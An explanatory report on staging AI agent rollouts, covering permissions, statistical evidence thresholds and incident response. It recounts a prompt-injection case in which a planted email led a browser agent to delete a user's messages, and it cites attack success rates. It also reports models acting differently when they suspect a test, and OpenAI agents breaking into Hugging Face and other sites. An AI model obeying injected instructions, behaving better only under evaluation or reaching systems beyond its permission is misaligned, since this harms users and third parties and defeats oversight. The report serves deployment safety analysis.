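A company that wants to start small has to decide what to limit. Announcements usually give a number of users, but risk also depends on what the agent can do. An agent that drafts replies exposes 1,000 people to much less risk than one that can empty their savings.

### Six choices in each stage

The company first chooses who gets the agent. For the 2025 pilot of its browser agent, Anthropic wanted people who were comfortable with an agent acting for them and whose computers held nothing safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. A failure would do less harm to these people than to a hospital.

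It then chooses how many people to admit, which affects both how soon a rare fault appears and how many people it can hurt.

The next choice is what the agent may read and do. Quartz (2026) reported that in May 2026 OpenAI let American subscribers to its Pro plan connect their bank accounts to ChatGPT, which could read balances and transactions but could not move money. Letting an agent read before letting it act is sensible, but read-only access can still cause harm. If the agent can also open web pages or send messages, an attacker may trick it into passing on what it has read.

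Limiting how much the agent may spend or change limits the damage it can do. If 10,000 users each have a limit of $50 a month, the agent can misspend at most $500,000 a month. A thousand users with a $500 limit could lose the same total, but a person who loses $500 is more likely to call a newspaper than one who loses $50.

The company also decides how long the agent works before someone checks it. Under the August 2026 rules in OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, people on the free plan could have three scheduled tasks, each running no more than once a day. Even with that limit, a user who checks the results only on Sundays may find that the agent has made the same mistake seven times.

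Finally, the company decides whether to allow actions that nobody can undo. Archiving an email is easy to undo, buying a coat takes some trouble to undo, and sending an email can't be undone. The company can make more actions reversible, for example by holding outgoing email for ten minutes or having the agent buy only refundable tickets.

### What to widen first

A rollout should usually start with reversible actions in low-stakes tasks, so that the company discovers faults where they do little damage. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain gave similar advice on 1 May in "Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services" (CISA, 2026). According to TechInformed, the agencies tell organisations to start with low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data before they expand an agent's autonomy, and not to give agents broad or unrestricted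 access. Until security practices and tests mature, the agencies want organisations to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" (quoted in TinyFish, a vendor's newsletter).

The company can add users fairly quickly while the agent can take only reversible actions. It takes many tasks to reveal a rare fault, and at this stage a fault will waste only a few minutes of somebody's time. The company can then add new permissions, with the user approving each action. Longer unsupervised work should come later, because a user who checks each step may catch faults that the company has missed. Large purchases and other actions that are hard to undo come last.

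A weakness of this order is that good results on harmless tasks are weak evidence of how an agent will handle dangerous ones. An agent that has sorted a million newsletters correctly may still book the wrong flight. Each new permission should therefore start with a small group of users, even when the agent already has a million.

### Anthropic's browser agent

Staged release of AI models goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI published successively larger versions of GPT-2, a text generator, over nine months. Anthropic's Claude in Chrome is a closer precedent for today's agents. It reads web pages, clicks links and fills in forms, using accounts the user has already logged in to. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes*, and the last row from its *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. Max is an expensive subscription for heavy users.

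| Date | Who had access | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | First release |
| 16 September | 10,000 Max subscribers | Longer tasks, which continue while the user looks at another tab |
| 29 September | Everyone left on the Max waiting list | Work across several tabs; a new default model |
| 24 November | All Max subscribers | Scheduled tasks; users can approve a whole plan at once |
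| 18 December | All paid plans | Repeating a recorded task; employers can restrict sites |
| 2026 | All paid plans, no longer as a test version | Acts without approval of every step, after an automatic check |

The main danger in Anthropic's Claude for Chrome pilot was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes a test email that claimed the user's messages had to be deleted for security reasons. The agent deleted them without asking. Across 123 test cases, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time, and new safeguards cut this to 11.2%. For the pilot, Anthropic also blocked financial sites and had the agent ask before it bought or published anything.

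When the agent acted without approval, 11.2% of deliberate attacks on it worked. Simon Willison, a software developer, called this "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such an agent could be a good idea. The figure overstates the danger of an ordinary task because it covers only deliberate attacks, and the number of users harmed also depends on how often they encounter one.

Suppose one task in 10,000 exposes the agent to an attack, 11.2% of attacks succeed, and each user gives the agent ten tasks a day. With 1,000 users, there would be one attack a day, and one would succeed about every nine days. With 10,000 users, more than one would succeed each day. Lowering the success rate to 1.4% would reduce that to about one a week, so an eightfold drop in the success rate would not quite make up for a tenfold increase in users.

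Anthropic made that tenfold increase after three weeks. The release notes for it list new abilities but no new attack rate. Anthropic published the 1.4% figure with the November expansion and said its security improvements had informed the decision to expand. It also warned that a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk". The November expansion was therefore closer to a real stage gate than the September increase, although Anthropic does not seem to have published in advance what rate would be low enough.

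The published rates come from three different tests.

| Test | Model and safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Before the new safeguards | 23.6% |
| August 2025 | With the new safeguards | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Sonnet 4, original safeguards | 10.7% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5, improved safeguards | 1.4% |
| 2026, stronger attacks | Opus 4.5, best safeguards of November 2025 | 16.7% |
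| 2026, stronger attacks | Opus 5, latest safeguards | 0% |
| 2026, stronger attacks | Fable 5, latest safeguards | 0.3% |

The attack success rate against Opus 4.5 rose from 1.4% to 16.7% because the attacks got better. A gate of "below 2%" would have let the agent through in November 2025 but stopped it on the later test. The company therefore has to specify the test as well as the number, and make the test harder as attackers improve.

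According to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, Claude can now finish a task without stopping at each step, but it still asks before some costly or irreversible actions, such as making a purchase or sharing personal data.

### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic planned the April 2026 release of Claude Mythos Preview around a different danger, mainly what users might do with a model so good at finding security flaws in software. The choice of users therefore mattered most. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names launch partners including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and says that more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to use the model for defence.

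Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) reports that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic chose them partly for how much good early access would do. It estimated that a major attack on most partners' software could affect more than 100 million people.

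A handful of people in a private online forum gained unauthorized access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, according to Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's systems. The people reportedly did not use the model for cybersecurity, but a company that gives 50 organisations access also depends on the security of its own suppliers and theirs.

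On 2 June, Anthropic said that a general release would need safeguards that it had not yet built and, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that a week later the company released Fable 5, a model with similar abilities and extra safeguards, to the general public. The safeguards may have been nearly ready on 2 June, since Anthropic says that it, two governments and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break them. But outsiders had no published threshold for judging the decision.

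Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, citing national security. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it believed the government was concerned about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and that it considered this bypass minor. The models came back in stages. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the government first allowed Mythos for more than 100 American companies and agencies, and that Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the following week. The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a model from hundreds of millions of people almost at once if the model runs on servers the developer controls.

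### OpenAI's Dots

*OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI offered Dots on its $100 Pro plan in September, tested it with selected Plus subscribers in November, and extended it to the $20 Plus plan on 2 December. On 12 November, OpenAI also began giving some American Pro subscribers Wallet, which lets an agent pay after the user has reviewed the shop, items and total and approved the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. Plus subscribers in the United States got Wallet on 2 December.

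Wallet followed the principle of starting each new permission with a small group, but the ability to sign in to websites with saved passwords did not, because it launched on the same day that Plus subscribers joined the rollout. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the user approves the sign-in once, and the agent then stays signed in until the session expires. The permission is broader than it looks, because one approval can cover a single purchase or many visits to an account.

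OpenAI also changed the models behind Dots during the rollout. Forlini reports that OpenAI began sending some tasks to cheaper models in November and released two more models about two weeks before the December expansion. Results from October may therefore be of little use for judging the agent that Plus subscribers received. OpenAI told reporters that Pro users had helped it make Dots more reliable, but it attributed the expansion to cheaper computing. Outsiders can't learn from either explanation how often Dots made serious mistakes.

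### Users who widen their own permissions

A stage can also grow after it begins because users loosen their own settings, as Anthropic found with Claude Code. In a pilot of 5,000 people who each run ten sessions a week, a similar rise from 20% to 40% in the share of sessions run without approval for each action would add 10,000 such sessions a week, doubling the total with no new users. Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so some of its rise may come from people who never wanted to approve each step and took a while to change the setting.

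People also seem to supervise difficult work less closely. Anthropic's study estimates that a human was involved in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, so actions on complex tasks were about two and a half times as likely to have no human involved. The model made these estimates, and it tended to label actions as having human involvement when they had none.

An influx of new users can hide this loosening of supervision. Claude Code's longest stretches of unsupervised work became somewhat shorter after mid-January 2026, while its user base was doubling, and Anthropic suspects that the new users were part of the reason. A company that tracks only the average could conclude that people are becoming more careful when its long-standing users are becoming less so. It should track users separately according to when they joined.

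Anthropic argues against requiring people to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily adding safety. The argument is reasonable, since someone who approves 200 harmless steps a day may approve a harmful one without reading it. Each stage could instead have a limit on the agent's autonomy that users cannot raise, with approval required only for actions that are hard to undo.

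### How staging goes wrong

Early users are often more expert than later ones, which makes an agent look safer than it is. Suppose an agent makes one serious error in 1,000 tasks. If early users catch 80% of these errors in time and later users catch 40%, the number of uncaught errors triples, from 0.2 to 0.6 per 1,000 tasks, although the agent has not changed. The company can detect this problem by giving some of the next group access early. OpenAI's November trial with Plus subscribers could have served this purpose, but only if it chose typical subscribers rather than the most enthusiastic ones.

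Anthropic and OpenAI both used price to decide who got access first. A high price limits the number of users and pays for the computing, but it selects wealthier users, who aren't necessarily more cautious. Someone paying $100 a month may delegate more to get good value from the subscription, and may have more money for the agent to lose. The company would learn more about its future customers from a lottery among applicants from every price tier, though it would earn less revenue.

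Employees usually use an agent before any customer does. Anthropic's staff used early versions of the browser agent to manage calendars and handle expense reports before the pilot began. If internal use has no gate of its own, it becomes an unexamined first stage, and perhaps the most dangerous one, because an employee's agent may be able to reach source code or customer records.

Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot recall it, and they can run it without the safeguards that surrounded it on the developer's servers. In Anthropic's latest browser test, attacks that reached Opus 5 succeeded 3.8% of the time without extra safeguards and never with them. A developer that intends to release a model for download should first run it as a hosted service through every earlier stage, and make the download available only at the last stage.

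Commercial dates can override all of this. Forlini reports that OpenAI was struggling to raise $20 billion and expected to burn $45 billion this year. Those finances make a long pause harder to afford, though they don't prove that money decided the timing of the December expansion. OpenAI also set the 13 January date for turning Dots on by default before it could know how the business trials would go. Rivals add pressure too. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, after which holding its own back would protect much less. A plan can allow for these pressures by giving an earliest date for each stage and never promising a latest one.

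### A plan for an email and purchasing agent

The numbers in this plan are illustrative. A company would adjust them to its own estimates of L and of the chance of a serious flaw.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Staff and paid testers | Volunteers, chosen by lottery from every price tier | The same, plus people who have never used an agent | Anyone who opts in |
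| How many | 200 | 5,000 | 50,000, of whom 2,000 can buy | No limit for email; buying opens in steps |
| What it may touch | A copy of each inbox | The real inbox | The inbox and 20 shops | The inbox and most shops, but never bank or password settings |
| How much it may spend or change | Drafts only | 20 emails a day, no purchases | 50 emails a day, $50 a month | Limits the user sets, up to $300 a month |
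| Time without a check | None | Until it wants to send something | One day | One week |
| Undoing mistakes | Delete the copy | It archives but never deletes; the user approves every email | Ten-minute delay on email; refundable goods only | It asks before any non-refundable purchase or first email to a stranger |

In stage 1, the agent works on a copy of the inbox and cannot reach the internet, so a bad draft stays inside the company. In stage 2, the agent handles real mail from ordinary customers, but a person checks each message before it goes out. Stage 2 should last several months because some complaints take a long time to arrive.

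In stage 3, the agent sends email and spends money without approval for the first time. It can reply to people the user already writes to, and only 2,000 users can let it buy things, with a limit of $50 a month each. They can lose at most $100,000 a month in total, so the company can promise to refund every mistaken purchase. With a million buyers and a $300 monthly limit, the maximum would be $300 million a month, so purchasing should open in steps during stage 4, perhaps to 20,000 people and then 200,000.

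Before stage 1 begins, the company writes down how many tasks each stage must cover and which failures will stop the rollout. It gives the power to stop the rollout to someone whose pay does not depend on sales. Engineers also need a separate switch for each permission, so that they can turn off purchasing after a fault without also turning off the agent's email access for every user.

Replacing the model counts as a change of stage. The company repeats the stage 1 tests on the new model, then releases it to a few thousand volunteers under stage 2 limits, while everyone else stays on the old one. If the new model is cheaper to run, the company will be tempted to skip these steps.

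## How much evidence should precede the next stage

Under the plan for an email and purchasing agent, the company must decide in advance how many tasks each stage must cover. That number depends on the failure rate the company can tolerate and how sure it wants to be that the agent stays below that rate.

### What a run without failures proves

If an agent's true rate of serious failure is f, it has a (1 − f)^n chance of completing n tasks without one. The company can rule out any rate so high that a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest rate it cannot rule out solves

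(1 − f)^n = 0.05, which gives f ≈ 3 ÷ n.

If no failures occur in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication.

To show that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, a company needs to see it complete about 30,000 tasks without a failure. Ten tasks without a failure rule out only failure rates above 26%. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a paper on when agents should act unattended, notes that the threshold of "ten clean approvals" was "chosen rather than derived".

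A requirement of 30,000 consecutive tasks without a failure can hold back agents that are reliable enough. An agent that fails once in 20,000 tasks fails half as often as the company allows, but has only a 22% chance of passing. If the company restarts the count after each failure, however, even a less reliable agent will eventually pass. An agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks has a 5% chance of completing its first 30,000 without a failure, but with repeated restarts it will pass after about 190,000 tasks on average. Restarting makes sense only if the company has repaired the fault.

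Even with a low failure rate, an agent is likely to fail at least once over enough tasks. At one failure in 10,000 tasks, it has a 63% chance of at least one failure in its next 10,000. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* therefore advises operators who have a failure budget for a period to use that budget to calculate the failure rate they need. Suppose the company expects a million purchases next quarter and will accept one serious failure on average. It needs a failure rate below one in a million. Showing that takes 3 million purchases without a serious failure, three times as many as the next stage will contain, so a smaller pilot can't provide the evidence.

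### What a small stage can miss

The chance that a stage of n tasks reveals a fault with rate f is about 1 − e^(−nf).

| Tasks in the stage | Fault occurs once in 100,000 tasks | Once in 1 million | Once in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | over 99% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 15 million | over 99% | over 99% | 78% |

Simulation can test an agent on more tasks without exposing customers to its failures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply and counted the misbehaviour. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. In their worst forecast for GPT-5.4, they predicted that the model would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies.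 The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000. They acknowledge that a million simulated conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a small test to forecast risk at a larger scale. They estimated the probability that each request would produce a harmful answer, rather than only recording whether it did. A request with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing harm looks safe if a tester tries it once. The probability for the riskiest request rose predictably as the number of requests grew, so they could extrapolate. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is accurate enough to warn a company of likely problems, but not to decide whether an agent should move to the next stage if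 a factor of ten separates an acceptable agent from an unacceptable one.

### How risk grows with scale

The company also needs to know how likely the next stage is to bring the first failure. Suppose it starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. Averaged over all those rates, the chance of n clean tasks is 1 ÷ (n + 1). The chance that the next m tasks are also clean, given that the first n were, is therefore

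(n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1).

After an agent completes 30,000 tasks without a failure, doubling that total carries about a 50% chance of a first failure. Increasing it tenfold, to 300,000, carries about a 90% chance.

These figures are too pessimistic for most agents. A uniform prior implies a 50% chance that the agent fails at more than half of its tasks, which nobody would believe of an agent that had passed ordinary testing. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should put what they know into the prior, partly because supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting conclusions. The Jeffreys prior, another common neutral choice, gives more weight to failure rates near zero and lowers the two risks to 29% and 68%.

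Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, developed a method for driverless vehicles that requires less guesswork. The company states only the probability, P, that the system has no serious fault, and the method assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose a fault would have a chance s of staying hidden through the first stage. If the next stage brings total exposure to c times its present level, the chance that it is clean is

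(P + (1 − P) × s^c) ÷ (P + (1 − P) × s).

The method uses the value of s that makes this lowest. In the earlier choice between launching, waiting and piloting, the agent had a 20% chance of a serious flaw, so P is 0.8. If exposure doubles, the worst case is a fault with a 47% chance of having stayed hidden so far. A more common fault would probably have appeared already, and a rarer one would probably stay hidden for longer.

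| Belief before the first stage | Risk of a first failure if total exposure doubles | If it grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Every failure rate is equally likely | 50% | 90% |
| Jeffreys prior | 29% | 68% |
| 80% chance of no serious fault | at most 6% | at most 15% |
| 90% chance of no serious fault | at most 3% | at most 7% |

In every row, the risk depends on the ratio of new exposure to old, and hardly at all on the number of tasks. A company that expands by the same factor each time therefore faces roughly the same risk at each stage. Ten doublings and three tenfold steps both multiply exposure by about 1,000, so an unrepaired fault is about as likely to appear eventually on either route. But the ten doublings give the company more chances to find and repair a fault.

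The company also takes on risk faster at each stage. In stage 3 of the plan, 2,000 people can let the agent buy things. If each makes one purchase a week, 30,000 clean purchases take 15 weeks. With 20,000 buyers, the next 30,000 take only a week and a half, so the company should plan its first review for then.

Steady growth has a milder version of this effect. Bishop and colleagues calculate that a company that starts out about 92% confident its system has no fault can be 95% confident of avoiding failure for five times as much use as the system has already had without failing. If the number of users stays constant, one year without failure justifies that confidence for five more. If the company has been adding users at a steady rate and keeps doing so, it justifies that confidence for only about a year and a half, because each later month contains more use.

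Aircraft certification can rest on the same reasoning. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that flight tests might provide about 1,000 flights, whereas an aircraft type may eventually make 100 million or more. The tests cannot support confidence in all of those flights, but they may be enough for a small fleet's first six months. If those months pass without failures, they provide evidence for operating a larger fleet over the next six.

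### A test that can stop early

A fixed target of 30,000 clean tasks gives the company no rule for what to do after one failure. A test devised by the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s provides such a rule. After each task, the company updates a score that compares how well the results fit an acceptable failure rate with how well they fit an unacceptable one.

Suppose one failure in 10,000 tasks is acceptable and one in 1,000 is not. The company will tolerate a 5% chance of stopping an acceptable agent and a 5% chance of passing an unacceptable one. A clean task is slightly more likely with the better agent, so it adds

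ln(0.9999 ÷ 0.999) ≈ 0.0009

to the score. A failure is ten times as likely with the worse agent, so it subtracts ln 10 ≈ 2.303. The company widens access when the score reaches ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 2.944 and stops when it falls to −2.944.

An agent with no failures passes after about 3,270 tasks (2.944 ÷ 0.0009). One failure cancels about 2,560 clean tasks, so an agent that has failed once needs about 5,830 clean tasks to pass. Two failures within roughly the first 1,840 tasks stop the stage.

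The test needs far fewer tasks than the 30,000 required by the rule of three because it only has to provide good evidence against the unacceptable failure rate, without showing that the agent meets the acceptable one. After 3,270 clean tasks, the 95% upper bound is about one failure in 1,090, and an agent that fails once in 3,000 tasks could easily pass. This may be good enough for sorting email. For payments, the company might make both rates 100 times lower, which would raise the number of clean tasks needed to about 330,000.

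The main advantage of Wald's test is that the company can check the results after every task without raising the error rates. If someone monitors an ordinary trial and stops it when the results look good, too many bad agents will pass. The testing schedule can also favour the developer. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) looks for the schedule that gives a manufacturer the best chance of demonstrating safety, and warns that overly aggressive road tests may cause accidents that reduce confidence. Whoever sets the gate should therefore also approve the schedule.

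### What drug trials do differently

Drug developers also work in stages. Phase 1 trials usually include a few dozen people, phase 2 trials up to several hundred, and phase 3 trials several hundred to a few thousand. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, the reaction could still affect one patient in 1,000. Aronson makes the same point in *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three* about side effects that first appear when a drug comes into wider use. Regulators accept this risk if the benefits are large enough, and continue to collect reports of harm after approval.

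AI companies could copy other practices from drug trials. Large trials usually set their stopping rules in advance, and an independent committee often sees the results before the sponsor does. Most phase 3 trials also have a comparison group, and an agent could be compared with the people who used to do its task. An agent that pays the wrong bill once in every 5,000 payments may be an improvement if its users used to make that mistake once in every 500.

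The statistics suit drugs better than agents, however, because a drug's formula stays the same from one phase to the next, and one patient's bad reaction rarely makes another patient's more likely.

### Why an agent's clean tasks count for less

Some tasks that look clean are failures nobody noticed. If the company catches only a quarter of serious failures, then after 30,000 apparently clean tasks the upper bound on the serious failure rate is 3 ÷ (0.25 × 30,000), or one in 2,500 instead of one in 10,000. The company can estimate the share it catches by planting known failures in the logs and counting how many its reviewers find.

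Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how hard it can be to find failures after the fact. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and identified three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The search missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth case, which dated from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. The problem may be growing, because the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening.

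Later stages also contain harder tasks, so the company should keep a separate count for each permission. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much a driverless vehicle's old record adds to confidence in its safety under new conditions. In its example, 200 clean trials in the new conditions give 84% confidence that the vehicle is safe. Adding 1,000 clean trials from the old conditions raises this only to 90%, and further old trials add almost nothing. The example also favors reusing old evidence, because the new conditions contain fewer dangerous situations than the old ones, while a stage that gives an agent new permissions usually contains more.

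The failure rate may also rise with scale because far more criminals will design scams for an agent with 10 million users than for one with 1,000. If the share of tasks that expose the agent to an attack rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, successful attacks become ten times as common per task, even though the agent is no worse at resisting them. An estimate like the earlier one for Claude in Chrome should therefore use the rate of exposure the company expects at the next stage.

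The formulas also assume that each task is an independent test. Suppose 300 users each give the agent 100 tasks, and a fault depends on how a user's accounts are set up. The company has tested 300 setups, not 30,000, and can conclude only that the fault affects fewer than about one user in 100. Copies of the same model also share its weaknesses, so if a large shop redesigns its checkout page, thousands of agents might place duplicate orders within an hour. The yearly failure rate could still look acceptable, but customers and journalists would see all the failures on the same day.

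An update can make evidence from the previous version irrelevant. Bishop and colleagues would carry that evidence over only if the company can convincingly show that the change did not make the system less safe. If 5,000 users each give an agent ten tasks a day, the agent completes about 3 million tasks in two months. If evidence doesn't carry over, a company that replaces the model every two months can't use a pilot of that size to show a failure rate below one in a million, however long the pilot lasts.

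### When the model suspects a test

Test tasks may not make up for a shortage of real ones, because many models can tell the two apart. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, when asked, classified at least 98.9% of traditional test transcripts as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. AISI found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

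A model can behave better when it suspects it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into cheating. It took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The study was a few days' work on a single environment, and the added text hardly changed the behaviour of the earlier Fable 5.1. If the effect is general, a test that the model recognises as a test could make failures seem about five times rarer than they are.

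In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction. All six models they compared made worse safety decisions in tests than in similar real use. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its performance substantially, improving it when the description was correct and worsening it when the description was wrong.

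A company can't apply a standard correction to its test results for an agent's awareness of being tested. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic reported that this awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, but gave little indication of whether the choices became safer or by how much. Until a company has measured the effect for its own agent, only tasks from real use should count towards the rule of three or Wald's test. A failed test can still stop a stage, because a failure is a reason to investigate even if the agent suspected it was being tested.

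### Near misses and severity

A company can learn from near misses, such as a payment that the user refused to approve or an email recalled during the ten-minute delay. Suppose one near miss in 50 would become a serious failure without the safeguard. If 100,000 tasks produce 20 near misses, the company can expect about 0.4 serious failures per 100,000 tasks, or one in 250,000, once it removes the safeguard. Without near misses to study, the company could conclude from 100,000 tasks with no failures only that the rate was below about one in 33,000.

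The figure of one in 50 is the weak point. Bishop and colleagues note that the major concern with such indicators is how they relate to actual accidents. The ratio may also get worse as users pay less attention, so the company should measure it again at each stage.

A company can weight failures by severity so that it doesn't treat them all alike. It might assign a weight of 1 to a mislabelled email, 50 to a wrong but refundable purchase, and 10,000 to a leaked private file. An agent that mislabels 300 emails and makes four such purchases over 100,000 tasks scores 500. An agent that mislabels 100 emails and leaks one private file over the same number of tasks scores 10,100, although it fails about a third as often.

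The first agent's score leaves out leaks that have not happened yet. After 100,000 tasks without a leak, the rule of three still allows a rate of up to three per 100,000, which would add 30,000 to the score. Adding an upper bound exaggerates the danger, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the exaggeration compounds when analysts combine several bounds. An average weighted by the probability of each leak rate is more useful. If the company began with a 10% belief in a fault that leaks one file per 100,000 tasks, the clean run lowers that belief to about 4%. The possible leak then adds about 390 to the score, almost as much as all the failures the company has seen.

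A weighted score can also hide a severe failure if the company divides it by the number of tasks, because a million sorted newsletters would make one leaked medical file look negligible. The gate therefore needs a separate rule that a single leak stops the rollout, regardless of the score.

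## What to do after a public failure

After a failure such as a leaked file or a drained account stops a rollout, the company has to limit what the agent can do, tell the people affected, publish what it knows, repair the fault and decide when to resume the rollout. It should start these steps in that order because the harm may still be growing, but it should let them overlap, since finishing each one before starting the next would take far too long.

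The best-documented response so far is OpenAI's, after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The failure happened during testing, so OpenAI had no customers' agents to withdraw, but it faced the same decisions.

### Stopping or narrowing the agent

A false alarm usually causes only a short interruption. If a pause does 1 unit of harm an hour and a real failure does 100, the company should pause whenever the alert has more than a 1% chance of being real. But a sudden stop can leave a customer with a hotel booked but no flight, and a careless shutdown can destroy the logs that investigators need. If the company knows which permission is at fault, it can turn off only that one. Otherwise it should stop everything.

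OpenAI's best chance to stop the test came before the break-in. According to OpenAI's technical report, on-call staff advised that the test could continue after an alert on 27 June. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected system offline and blocked the weaknesses it had found. It resumed testing on 7 July, before the leaders handling the incident understood what the agents were doing. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July.

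After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI blocked the test within about a day. It stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July and shut down one more version from the same family on 29 July. The UK AI Security Institute was quicker when OpenAI models misbehaved in its own tests on 28 July. According to OpenAI, the institute contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it, though the institute already knew what had happened to Hugging Face.

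OpenAI announced a stricter rule in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In June, staff needed a reason to stop an activity. Now they are expected to pause it if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

Thirty minutes is still a long time for a consumer agent. In stage 3 of the plan for an email and purchasing agent, 50,000 users who each reached the limit of 50 emails a day would send about 52,000 in half an hour. The ten-minute delay would let the company cancel only the last third of them. The most serious alerts should therefore pause the agent automatically, which OpenAI says is its eventual goal.

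### Telling the people affected

People who learn of a failure quickly can change a password or cancel a card. An early notice may alarm some people unnecessarily, and one that describes an unfixed security hole helps attackers. The company can avoid most of these problems by telling people how to protect themselves and leaving the technical details for later.

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were involved, and told Hugging Face the same day. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive later asked OpenAI for full details and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence.

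Others waited longer. By late September OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties and was still searching its records, working backwards month by month from July, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). OpenAI started with cases where its models might have bypassed security controls or disrupted a service, a sensible order when there are too many cases to handle at once.

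In June, moderators of a German wiki were deleting pages created by OpenAI's agents. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI. Outside researchers inferred that employees had found the agents and shut them down. OpenAI did not publicly acknowledge the episode until September.

### Publishing what is known

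If a developer waits to publish an account of the failure, someone else may publish one first, but first accounts are often wrong. OpenAI initially treated the break-in mainly as a security problem and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. A correction like this does little damage if the first statement was clear about what remained uncertain.

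| Date in 2026 | What became public | Who published it first |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | The break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI's models were responsible | OpenAI |
| Late July | The agents had accessed four more services | OpenAI |
| 26 August | A technical report and a plan | OpenAI |
| Early September | Agents had taken over a German wiki | Reuters |
| 9 September | Agents had reached at least 12 more websites | Outside researchers |
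| 16 September | Six more incidents, the earliest from October 2025 | OpenAI |
| 25 September | Agents had posted 53 user images online | OpenAI |

OpenAI's first disclosure came promptly, two days after the alert. The company then promised a technical report without giving a date (Fortune, 2026) and published it five weeks later. OpenAI was unusually candid in the report about missed warnings. But the wiki story broke about ten days later, so anyone who had taken the report as a full account of the agents' behaviour had reason to doubt the rest of it.

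OpenAI also limited the outside review. It brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both nonprofits that study AI risk, but gave them only a few days on site. Their review covered roughly the week of the break-in. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had denied the reviewers any information. David Krueger, an AI researcher quoted by Nolan, pointed out that such groups also depend on the company's goodwill for future access.

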